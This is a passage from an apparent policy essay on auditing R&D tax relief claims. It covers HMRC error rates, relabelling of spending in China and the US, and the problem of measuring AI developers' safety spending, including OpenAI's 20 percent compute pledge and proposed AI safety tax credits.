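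HMRC gives an invented example of the last possibility. An agent who knows little about a restaurant's business persuades it to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 of relief and pays the agent £1,600. A year later, HMRC tells it to repay the £4,000 with interest. Unless the agent returns the fee, the restaurant has lost at least £1,600 by claiming.

The example helps explain how so many claims could contain no research when so few showed signs of fraud. In the second programme, claims with signs of fraud made up about 5 percent of the value, while 26 percent of the value was wrong. Even if the claims with signs of fraud were entirely wrong, they would account for only about a fifth of the loss. Some other claimants may also have been dishonest, because an officer needs evidence of intent to identify fraud, and a company that knows its claim is weak can say it relied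 on its adviser.

### More staff, more information and fewer claims

By 2024, HMRC had more than 500 people working on these claims. Under regulations that took effect on 8 August 2023, companies must also submit an additional information form that describes their projects and names any adviser who helped with the claim. Some companies must also tell HMRC in advance that they intend to claim.

The share of companies that failed to meet the form requirement fell from about 45 percent in the early period to about 15 percent by November 2023, according to HMRC figures in CIOT's *R&D compliance activity and new compliance measures* (2023). A company could fail because of a typing error in its tax reference or accounting dates. HMRC has let companies correct such errors since July 2025, according to its *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*.

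HMRC does not regulate tax agents, so it tried to make bad claims less profitable for them. In more than 90 percent of claims with signs of fraud, the payment was to go into a bank account that did not belong to the claimant company, often the agent's. New rules in late 2023 and 2024 mostly ended that practice. HMRC also assigned managers to work with agents who repeatedly made similar mistakes, and set up an anti-abuse unit that has worked with the advertising regulator to remove false claims of HMRC approval.

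HMRC also wrote directly to about 7,500 care homes in July 2023 to explain what counts as research, because agents had been approaching businesses that seldom do any.

For accounting periods beginning in April 2024 or later, the government merged the two schemes but kept a separate, more generous one for loss-making small companies that spend heavily on research. Fewer small companies could then get the most generous relief, which reduced the reward for a wrong claim. The government still had to decide what counted as research.

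The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most where spending was below £20,000 and, by sector, in the arts, entertainment, hotels and restaurants. HMRC would expect little research in these groups, so the reforms probably removed many bad claims. They may have removed good ones too. In the second random programme, about half of the claims below £20,000 were fully correct, and a small company might decide that £4,000 of relief isn't worth the extra forms and the risk of an enquiry.

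Britain is also testing a form of advance approval. On 18 May 2026, HMRC started a free, voluntary 12-month pilot in which small and medium-sized companies can ask about specific complex or risky parts of a claim before filing it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. The pilot is narrower than Canada's pre-claim approval, which covers whole projects.

### Later estimates and forecasts

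HMRC needs several years to measure the error rate, because companies file long after they do the work and an enquiry takes months. Until then, it publishes a forecast. The table compares the first figure for each year with the latest one.

| Year | First estimate | Latest estimate | Amount | How HMRC got the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1,127 million | Random enquiries |
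| 2021–22 | 4.9% | 17.6% | £1,337 million | Random enquiries |
| 2022–23 | 13.3% | 9.9% | £759 million | Random enquiries |
| 2023–24 | 7.8% | 6.4% | £493 million | Random enquiries |
| 2024–25 | 5.9% | 5.3% | £442 million | Forecast |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 5.3% | £475 million | Forecast |

The random enquiries covered only small and medium-sized companies. Until 2026, HMRC assumed an error rate for large businesses based on its estimate of unpaid corporation tax. That year, experienced staff reviewed a random sample of 106 large claims to produce the 2023–24 figure. The estimated error rate for large businesses rose from 0.8 to 1.3 percent, which the auditor attributed to the better method.

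The measured rate has fallen sharply since 2021–22, but the figures are not exactly comparable. *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*, by the advisory firm ABGI UK, explains that from 2022–23 HMRC has counted only spending that companies incurred in the year itself.

The samples are also small, so the margins of error are wide. For 2023–24, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.8 to 11.1 percent. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the measured rate fell from 14.7 percent in 2022–23 to 11.1 percent a year later, but HMRC acknowledges that the difference could be due to chance. The earlier fall, from 25.8 percent in 2021–22, is much less likely to be due to chance.

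The two forecasts provide no new evidence that small companies are making better claims, because HMRC assumes an error rate of 11.0 percent for them in both years, almost the same as it measured for 2023–24. It assumes 1.3 percent for large businesses. The overall rate falls to 5.3 percent mainly because large businesses account for more of the spending. HMRC's figures imply that small and medium-sized companies' share of the relief is forecast to fall from about 53 percent in 2023–24 to about 42 percent in 2025–26.

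HMRC has started a fourth random programme, but when it prepared the July 2026 report it had finished only 61 percent of the enquiries, which was too few to use. It will probably not publish a measured rate for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts.

The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts in 2026, partly because of these errors. It has done so every year since 2019–20. The office welcomed the falling rate but described the 11.1 percent rate in the small-company scheme as among the highest in any government spending programme.

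### Genuine claims that HMRC refused

In a letter of 3 July 2023, the tax advisers' body CIOT (2023) accepted that error and fraud were significant but objected to how HMRC conducted its enquiries. According to Tax Journal's summary, the complaint was that officers checked large numbers of claims by sending standard letters and gave companies little chance to discuss their research with anyone. This is a serious weakness when the test depends on what a competent professional knows, because an officer without that knowledge may need to speak to someone who has it.

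HMRC promised to improve the quality of its work, but replied that half of all claims, and 75 percent of those under £10,000, were wrong, and that these figures "demand urgent action". It added that agents represented about 90 percent of claimants, so their profession shared responsibility.

The figure for small claims was less reliable than HMRC suggested in its reply. In the second random programme, only about 45 percent of claims with less than £10,000 of spending were wrong in whole or in part, and the rate for such a narrow group can change a lot from one sample to the next. Overall, only half of claims were found to be wrong, so an officer could not safely refuse a claim just because it resembled others.

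Advisers accuse HMRC of doing roughly that. Its fraud investigators can correct a tax return without opening a formal enquiry, and they used this power on 2,440 research claims in 2024, up to 12 November, compared with 670 in 2023. The accounting firm Price Bailey obtained the figures, and one of its partners told *Taxation* that HMRC seemed to be making "blanket determinations" based on the type of company instead of examining individual claims. HMRC could answer that the power lets it deal quickly with many similar false claims. Neither the increase in corrections nor their speed shows how many were wrong.

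HMRC's records support both sides. In 2023–24, it carried out 9,700 compliance checks, changed the claim in 77 percent of them, and settled 89 percent by agreement. In the 251 internal reviews completed at companies' request, reviewers upheld 214 decisions, varied 33 and cancelled fewer than five. Only one case reached a tribunal hearing that year, and HMRC won it.

But companies also made 423 complaints about HMRC's service, twice as many as the year before, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it resolved. An upheld complaint may concern delay or poor communication, so it doesn't mean that the claim was good. A company with £10,000 at stake might also agree to give up a sound claim because an adviser and an appeal would cost more, so agreement doesn't prove that a claim was bad.

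The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, decided against HMRC in *Get Onbord Ltd v HMRC* (2024). The company had developed software that used AI to automate a business's checks on the identity and risk of new customers. HMRC thought the company had only used existing technology in a routine way. The tribunal accepted the evidence of the company's witness that the work had faced real technological uncertainty, and HMRC lost because it had not brought an expert or other evidence to contradict him.

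In *Siemer* and *Vortex*, the US and Canadian governments won without independent experts because the companies' evidence was too weak. *Get Onbord* shows that once a company has given a credible technical account of its work, a tax office can't rely on the burden of proof alone and needs someone who can answer that account. If officers made mistakes in the random enquiries similar to those in *Get Onbord*, HMRC's estimates are too high, but one tribunal case can't show by how much.

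HMRC has begun to bring in outside knowledge. An expert advisory panel held its first full meeting in January 2026.

### What happens at a threshold

A random enquiry can find spending that breaks the rules, but it can't show how the company would have described the spending if there had been no tax relief. Some relabelling also stays within the rules. If a company has always recorded its engineers' qualifying research as product support, moving their pay to the research account may produce a correct claim without any new research.

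Economists have tried to measure relabelling by studying how companies respond when the reward changes. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) examines a Chinese programme that cuts the tax rate of companies whose research spending is above a set share of their sales. From 2008, a qualifying company paid 15 percent tax on its profit instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, small companies had to spend at least 6 percent of sales on research, medium-sized ones 4 percent and large ones 3 percent. Companies also had to meet other conditions, such as working in an approved field of technology.

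The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, so a small change in reported research can save a lot of tax. Suppose a medium-sized company has sales of 100 million yuan, profit of 10 million yuan and research spending of 3.9 million yuan, and pays 2.5 million yuan in tax. If it reports another 100,000 yuan as research, it reaches 4 percent and, if it meets the other conditions, pays only 1.5 million. The company saves ten yuan in tax for each extra yuan it reports, whereas an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents under the US simplified method.

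Without a reward at the threshold, about as many companies should report research spending of 3.9 percent of sales as report 4.1 percent. Chen and his colleagues found too few companies just below each threshold and too many at or just above it. When the government changed the thresholds in 2008, the clusters moved to the new ones. This is strong evidence that companies were responding to the tax cut, since nothing about research itself would lead them to spend exactly 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales on it.

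Companies could also cluster at a threshold by hiring more scientists, so the researchers looked for signs of relabelling in other costs. Chinese accounting rules put research within administrative expenses, a broad category that also covers the cost of running the company, so a company could relabel some of its running costs as research. In the tax data, other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds, just where reported research rose.

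The researchers then built a model of how companies choose between doing more research and relabelling, and fitted it to these patterns. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. The programme still produced some real research. Doubling a company's research would raise its productivity by 9 percent, according to their model.

The abrupt drop is hard to explain without relabelling. A company might cut its office costs to pay for real research, but it has no obvious reason to do so exactly at the threshold. The 24.2 percent estimate is less certain, because it depends on the model's assumptions about what relabelling costs a company and how research affects productivity. The method also can't show which companies relabelled, and it misses costs they moved from categories other than administration. It works best near a threshold, so a company well above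 the minimum could relabel every year without creating a visible cluster.

A fixed minimum gives companies a reason to relabel other costs as research, because they get the whole reward on reaching it. A company just below the minimum can gain a lot by relabelling a few doubtful costs, and everyone in the company can see how much more it needs. An AI developer that pledged a minimum share of its spending to safety would face the same pressure.

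Chen and his colleagues found in simulations that a threshold can still encourage research more effectively than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. An ordinary credit rewards every company for each extra yuan it relabels, whereas a threshold doesn't reward relabelling by companies that are too far below it to catch up or have already passed it.

### Relabelling under the US credit

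The US credit has no single threshold of this kind, so researchers need other evidence. *Limits of Tax Regulation* (2019), by Laplante, Skaife, Swenson and Wangerin, reports evidence that US companies classify ordinary business costs as research to earn a larger credit. The finding matches Congress's 1986 concern about ordinary product development and suggests that the later definitions and exclusions did not fully solve the problem.

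This kind of evidence is harder to interpret than the Chinese clusters. If a company's reported research rises and its other operating costs fall, it may have relabelled some costs, or it may have moved staff from sales to a real research project. A researcher can compare the company with similar ones or look at how its incentive to claim changed, but can't tell which explanation is right for an individual company without seeing what the staff did.

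A study of published accounts would also miss a company that keeps its published research figure unchanged but adds ordinary engineering to its qualified research expenses. Conversely, a company might move a cost into research in its accounts for reasons unrelated to tax, such as looking more innovative to investors.

An officer carrying out a random enquiry can catch a false claim that looks normal in the accounts by asking for test results and interviewing the engineers. But the officer examines a few hundred claims and may misjudge the technology, while an economist can study thousands of companies without judging any project. The British and Chinese percentages also measure different things. HMRC's 16.7 percent is the share of tax relief that companies should not have received, whereas the 24.2 percent for China is a share of reported research spending, and some of that spending might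 have passed an audit.

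## 2023 to 2026: applying the method to AI safety spending

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ten months later, people familiar with the work said the company had delivered far less. An advocacy group and two law professors have since proposed tax credits for AI safety research. Either credit would require officials to decide what counts as safety spending.

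### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which is work on getting systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. *Compute* is computing power, mainly time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI also set up a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It called this team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

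Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people who said the team's compute never came close to 20 percent. The team received a share of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between those reviews. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

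In July 2024, five US senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to meet the 20 percent pledge or, if it did not plan to meet it, what percentage it was devoting to safety, according to Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. Because the senators had asked for a current percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to meet the pledge, OpenAI could answer without giving one.

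### What the promise could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, an outsider could not show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

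The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has secured 100 million chip-hours when it makes such a pledge, so it must devote 20 million to safety. If it later buys more chips and uses 1 billion chip-hours over the four years, it can keep the pledge by devoting 2 percent of that compute to safety. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute the company used would expect 200 million.

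The range of work that counted also grew. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse and bias. In August 2024, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would give at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. The company told the senators that it had always intended this. The 2023 announcement supports counting other teams' work, but only their work on superintelligence alignment. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice would fit the 2024 wording much better than the 2023 wording.

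A consistency rule like the research credit's would have required OpenAI to show its progress under both definitions.

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent and uses this figure to argue for subsidies in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). Kahn's article includes the same numbers, but only as an example of how a delayed schedule might begin. It gives no measured share.

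An examiner with access to OpenAI's files could probably have measured the team's compute. The quarterly budgets and rejected requests would show how much the team asked for and received, and any logs of who ran which job would show how much it used. Like the feed recipes in *George*, these are records a company keeps to run its business. But the examiner would still have needed OpenAI to say which work counted, over what period, and as a share of what total.

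### A 25 percent credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology policy group, proposed a tax credit in 2025 to encourage developers to do more of this work. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would receive 25 percent of its qualifying spending in eight areas:

- security against attacks and unauthorized access
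- alignment with human values
- transparency, including research on how models reach their answers
- governance and risk management
- data privacy
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- collaboration between people and AI

The developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish its findings, except where security required withholding them. It would also have to maintain a public policy on how it assesses and responds to risks. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

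Axios reported that ARI wanted Republicans to include the credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package because they had little interest in new AI regulation. Congress passed the package that July without the credit.

ARI's longer explanation leaves the size of the subsidy unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* uses the example of a hypothetical developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. In the example, Matrix can exempt income equal to 25 percent of its qualifying research, or $10 million, from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, while an ordinary tax credit of $10 million would save it the full $10 million. The government would therefore pay about 5 cents per dollar of research under Haykel's example and 25 cents under an ordinary credit.

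The requirement to increase spending has a similar problem. Haykel writes that it would prevent the credit from subsidizing existing research, but he applies the 25 percent to all of Matrix's research instead of only the increase. Suppose Matrix spent $40 million last year and $39.5 million this year, so it would get no credit. If it relabelled $1 million of ordinary engineering as safety research, it would report $40.5 million and earn a credit of about $10.1 million. If the credit covered only the increase, the same relabelling would earn $125,000. As with the Chinese tax cut, a company just below the threshold could gain far more than the amount it relabelled.

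A developer could also qualify by timing its spending. If it spent $40 million every year, it would never qualify. If it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would spend the same amount overall and collect $15 million every second year. The US research credit's simplified method makes this harder by using a three-year average.

The eight areas are broad enough to include a lot of ordinary product work. A developer might need data privacy research to satisfy its customers, and a project on collaboration between people and AI could consist of designing a better chatbot screen. Some of the areas also fall outside the research credit, which excludes social science and management studies. An examiner would therefore need new definitions instead of simply applying the four-part test to safety projects.

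Haykel sees publication as a direct way for outsiders to judge the research. Other researchers could say whether a paper addressed a real safety problem, but the paper would be poor evidence of what the work cost. Two teams could publish similar results after spending $1 million and $20 million, and a developer could count the full cost of a training run as the cost of an experiment that used a small part of it.

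Many developers may also have no taxable profit, so a credit that only reduces their tax would give them nothing at first. Haykel suggests the government could pay the credit in cash or let developers sell it to other companies. Either option would help more developers, but it would let a company with no tax bill profit from a weak claim.

An online post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, considers letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of their safety costs. At a 21 percent tax rate, that would be worth 10.5 cents for each dollar spent. The author concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits. One problem is that the tax office would need a specialist department or have to leave most of the work to NIST. Another is that the government could require safety measures instead of paying companies to adopt them.

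### Credits, penalties and recapture

Arbel and Mirit Eyal-Cohen, a tax law professor at the same university, propose a larger scheme in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, because developers keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. Their scheme would include a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety work.

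According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, a 2025 draft of the proposal tied the credit to spending that officials could verify, such as staff training, alignment research, tests against attacks, and research on how models make decisions. The draft accepted that nobody had precise measures of safety spending, but argued that waiting for them would favour spending on capability, and that the government should start with broad categories and refine them later.

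The US research credit shows the drawback of starting this way, since it went more than 20 years without lasting general rules. But Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have a point, because a legislature that insisted on a perfect definition of research might never have created the credit.

Spending can also be easy to verify but do little for safety. An invoice proves that a company paid for a training course, but not that the course made any AI system safer.

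The draft would have relied on the IRS's experience with research claims, detailed safety documentation from developers, and industry benchmarks, according to a summary of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) on Arbel's website. The IRS has long experience with these claims, but it has lost many of the engineers who judged them. Documentation written for the credit would need the same caution as the consultants' studies in *Siemer* and *George*. Arbel himself points out a problem with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Studies have found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable in general, so a higher score is weak evidence that a developer spent more on safety.

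In his 2026 essay, Arbel writes that his article with Eyal-Cohen designs attestation and audit mechanisms to distinguish safety work from capability work. An *attestation* is a signed conclusion by an independent practitioner, such as an accountant, on whether a claim meets stated criteria. Its usefulness depends on those criteria, because if a developer defines safety to include everything that makes a model's answers more reliable, an accountant could truthfully confirm a spending figure that most safety researchers would consider inflated.

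Taking back the credit after a serious safety failure would give developers another reason to be careful, but it would not identify false claims. A developer that did excellent research could still have an accident, and one that relabeled ordinary engineering as safety research could avoid one by luck. Developers might also become less willing to report accidents if a report could cost them years of tax credits.

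### The orphan drug credit

Narotzki's review and Arbel's essay use the orphan drug credit as a model. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged pharmaceutical companies to develop treatments for rare diseases, which often have too few patients to make a drug profitable. Arbel writes that hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. He argues that the companies already had enough money, and that the credit changed where they spent it. In his view, the problem with AI developers is also where they spend their money.

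The credit, now in section 45C of the tax code, pays 25 percent of the cost of testing a drug on people. In 2017, Congress halved the rate from 50 percent. Before a company can claim a trial's costs, it must ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate the drug as a treatment for a rare disease. The disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must show that it cannot expect US sales to cover the drug's costs.

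The FDA therefore decides whether the drug serves the purpose the credit favours, and the IRS checks the costs. Germany divides the work on its research credit the same way. Under ARI's plan, the IRS could ask NIST for help with definitions but would still have to classify each developer's work itself. Congress could instead let a technical agency designate safety projects before developers claim tax relief for them.

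The agency would have a harder job than the FDA, which can check a patient count without asking about the company's motives. No comparable number determines whether a project is safety research. The FDA also has to stop companies from presenting part of a common disease as a rare one. Its rules require the company to explain, based on the drug's properties, why the drug would be unsuitable for the remaining patients. An AI agency would similarly have to decide whether a project was safety research or a small part of an ordinary product under a new name.

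The cost of a drug trial is also easier to separate from other spending. The same drug can treat a rare disease and a common one, but the company usually runs separate trials for each, with different patients and protocols. An AI developer can use one training run to make a model both safer and more useful. The FDA oversees drug trials for reasons unrelated to tax, so a tax examiner can compare a claim with the trial's records. Much AI safety research takes place inside companies, without such oversight.

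The orphan drug law also prevents a company from claiming the research credit and the orphan drug credit for the same testing cost. ARI says its credit should complement existing research incentives but does not set a similar limit. Much experimental work on AI safety could already qualify for the research credit. If a developer could claim both credits, an extra dollar of wages could earn it 25 cents from the safety credit and 14 cents from the research credit in the first year, before any adjustment to its deductions.

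### One budget, several answers

An invented example shows how much the rules can change a safety spending claim. A developer spends $1 billion a year on research and development and reports $300 million of it as safety:

- It spends $60 million on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- It spends $60 million on filters that detect and block misuse.
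- It spends $180 million on preference training for a commercial model. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains its model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

Suppose all the interpretability and filter work is for safety, but only 40 percent of the preference training is. The other 60 percent makes the model more helpful, better at following instructions, or more pleasant to use.

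| Rule | What counts | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every project with a safety aim | All three projects | $300 million | 30% |
| Divide mixed work in proportion | Interpretability, filters and 40% of the preference training | $192 million | 19.2% |
| Count a project only if it is at least 80% safety work | Interpretability and filters | $120 million | 12% |
| Apply the 80% rule, then test smaller parts | Interpretability, filters and a $50 million part of the preference training | $170 million | 17% |

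The last row uses the research credit's shrink-back rule. The $50 million part of preference training might be teaching the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If 85 percent of that part is safety work, all $50 million counts as safety spending. The total then includes $7.5 million that was not for safety, but leaves out $29.5 million of safety work in the other $130 million.

The proportional split gives the most accurate total if the 40 percent estimate is right, but that estimate could be very hard to make. The developer might find that 40 percent of the comparisons involved harmful requests but used only 15 percent of the computing time. Based on computing time, the safety total drops to $147 million, or 14.7 percent. Some comparisons also serve both purposes. Training a model not to invent medical facts makes it safer and more useful, and timesheets can't show how much of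 the cost belongs to each.

An 80 percent rule removes the need for an exact split, but it makes the result depend on where one project ends and the next begins. The developer could combine its interpretability and filter work with $60 million of preference training and call it all one safety programme. If 40 percent of the preference training was for safety, the programme would be exactly 80 percent safety work, and all $180 million, or 18 percent of the budget, would count. An examiner would have to fix the boundaries of each project before knowing which arrangement produced the highest figure. In the US research credit, the business component partly sets these boundaries, but an AI developer could plausibly call a whole model, a training method or a single safeguard a component.

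A public pledge would make these choices matter more. If the developer had promised 20 percent, it would fall just short under the proportional split. Raising the estimate for preference training from 40 to 45 percent would bring the total to $201 million, or 20.1 percent, without changing any of the work.

The developer might have done most of the preference training even without a safety aim, because customers want a model that follows instructions. Suppose it would have spent $150 million on that training anyway. Under the reasoning in *Union Carbide*, an examiner would count only the other $30 million, bringing total safety spending to $150 million, or 15 percent. This is the best way to measure how much extra the company spent on safety. But it requires evidence of what the company would have spent without a safety aim, and a company has little reason to prepare that hypothetical budget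 before anyone asks.

The share also depends on which total is used. If the developer also spends $3 billion on serving customers, sales and administration, its $300 million of safety spending is 30 percent of its research budget but only 7.5 percent of its total spending. A research credit claim avoids this problem because the company claims a dollar amount, but a safety claim stated as a share needs definitions of both safety spending and the total.

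If a safety credit adopted the research credit's rule on rented computers, it could also exclude chips that a developer reserves for its own use, and therefore much of the computing power in a pledge like OpenAI's.

### Method and purpose

Eligibility for the research credit depends mainly on how a company worked, and engineers usually leave evidence of that even if nobody wrote down why the company wanted the product. Whether work counts as safety research depends more on its purpose. A researcher studying how a model stores facts might want to detect lies, correct errors in a commercial product, or make the model cheaper to run. The experiment could be the same in all three cases, so good records of it would not show whether it was safety research. The Australian dominant purpose test is therefore a closer comparison than the US four-part test.

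That test could lower the invented developer's figure further. If the company built the misuse filters mainly because business customers would not buy the model without them, the filters would not count. The preference training as a whole would not count either, since most of it served other aims. That would leave only the $60 million spent on interpretability, or 6 percent of the budget. This seems too strict, because filters can prevent harm even if the company built them to win customers. But a rule that counted everything with a safety benefit would include ordinary work such as fixing errors in the model's code.

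An examiner could avoid some arguments about motives by asking what the work was supposed to change. A project might count if the developer had named a specific danger beforehand, explained how the work could reduce it, and tested whether it did. This test would be closer to the research credit's process of experimentation requirement. A developer could still choose dangers to fit work it had already planned, so the examiner would need someone with technical knowledge to judge whether the explanation was credible.

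The research test would also exclude some work that clearly concerns safety. If a developer runs the same tests for dangerous abilities on every new model, then once the tests are routine they involve no new uncertainty about method, and the US credit excludes ordinary quality-control testing. Safety staff who watch for misuse or respond to accidents may not be doing research either. A developer should leave this work out of a claim about "safety research" but can reasonably include it in one about "safety spending". OpenAI's 2023 pledge was about solving a research problem, while Altman's later phrase, "safety efforts", could cover both research and other safety work.

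### Who has to prove the claim

A company that claims the research credit must keep records and prove its claim, and someone signs the return under penalty of perjury. A developer that makes a voluntary statement about safety spending may have none of these duties. If it releases no records, the burden of proof falls on anyone who doubts the statement, and the people best able to disprove it are usually the developer's employees. In *Suder*, the government could call former employees as witnesses. Kahn's sources, by contrast, would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, though it told the senators it would not enforce them.

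Some laws may apply to false statements about safety spending. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act requires them to publish their approach to these risks and report serious incidents, but not to say how much they spend on safety. A false spending figure might break the rule on misleading statements, but the state would have to prove this, and the Act protects statements that a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A promise like "20 percent" would be hard to prosecute because it has several reasonable meanings.

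Stricter rules for voluntary claims could also discourage developers from making them. If a company risks a penalty for publishing an inaccurate safety spending figure but not for staying silent, its lawyers may advise it not to publish one. A tax credit avoids this because the company has to submit a claim to get the money. A government that wanted figures without paying for them would probably have to require them from every large developer.

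### Would developers bother to cheat?

Arbel accepts that the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work is the most serious objection to a safety credit. He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to redirect a modest safety subsidy, especially since discovery could damage their reputations.

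This is a good argument against one kind of abuse. A developer that wants to spend another $100 million on a more capable model doesn't need to disguise the money as safety research. But relabelling requires no elaborate scheme and redirects no money, because the developer does the same work and describes it differently. In the invented example, it could report all $180 million of its preference training as safety work when only $72 million of it was. At 25 percent, the additional $108 million would bring in $27 million, much more than even an expensive consultant's study would cost.

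The damage to a company's reputation also depends on whether anyone can show that it did something wrong. If reasonable people disagree about how much of preference training is for safety, a company can defend a generous estimate as an honest judgment. The British random enquiries suggest that a company can claim too much without planning a fraud, by making careless estimates or trusting an adviser who gains from a larger claim.

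The low error rate among large British businesses also supports Arbel's view. The leading AI developers are large too, and may have more to lose from a scandal than from giving up a small credit. But the British businesses have their own compliance managers at HMRC, which applies a definition it has used for years. A safety credit would begin without dedicated compliance managers or an established definition.

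Arbel's point about the size of the subsidy raises a problem for the credit itself, which he hopes would influence how a research director allocates chips among teams. A 25 percent credit would reduce the cost of a $2 chip-hour to $1.50, if computing costs qualified. But if chips are scarce and the product team expects to earn $3 from the same hour, the director would still have a financial reason to favor that team. The credit could therefore be too small to change what the developer does, but large enough to justify its tax department spending a few weeks looking for work to relabel.
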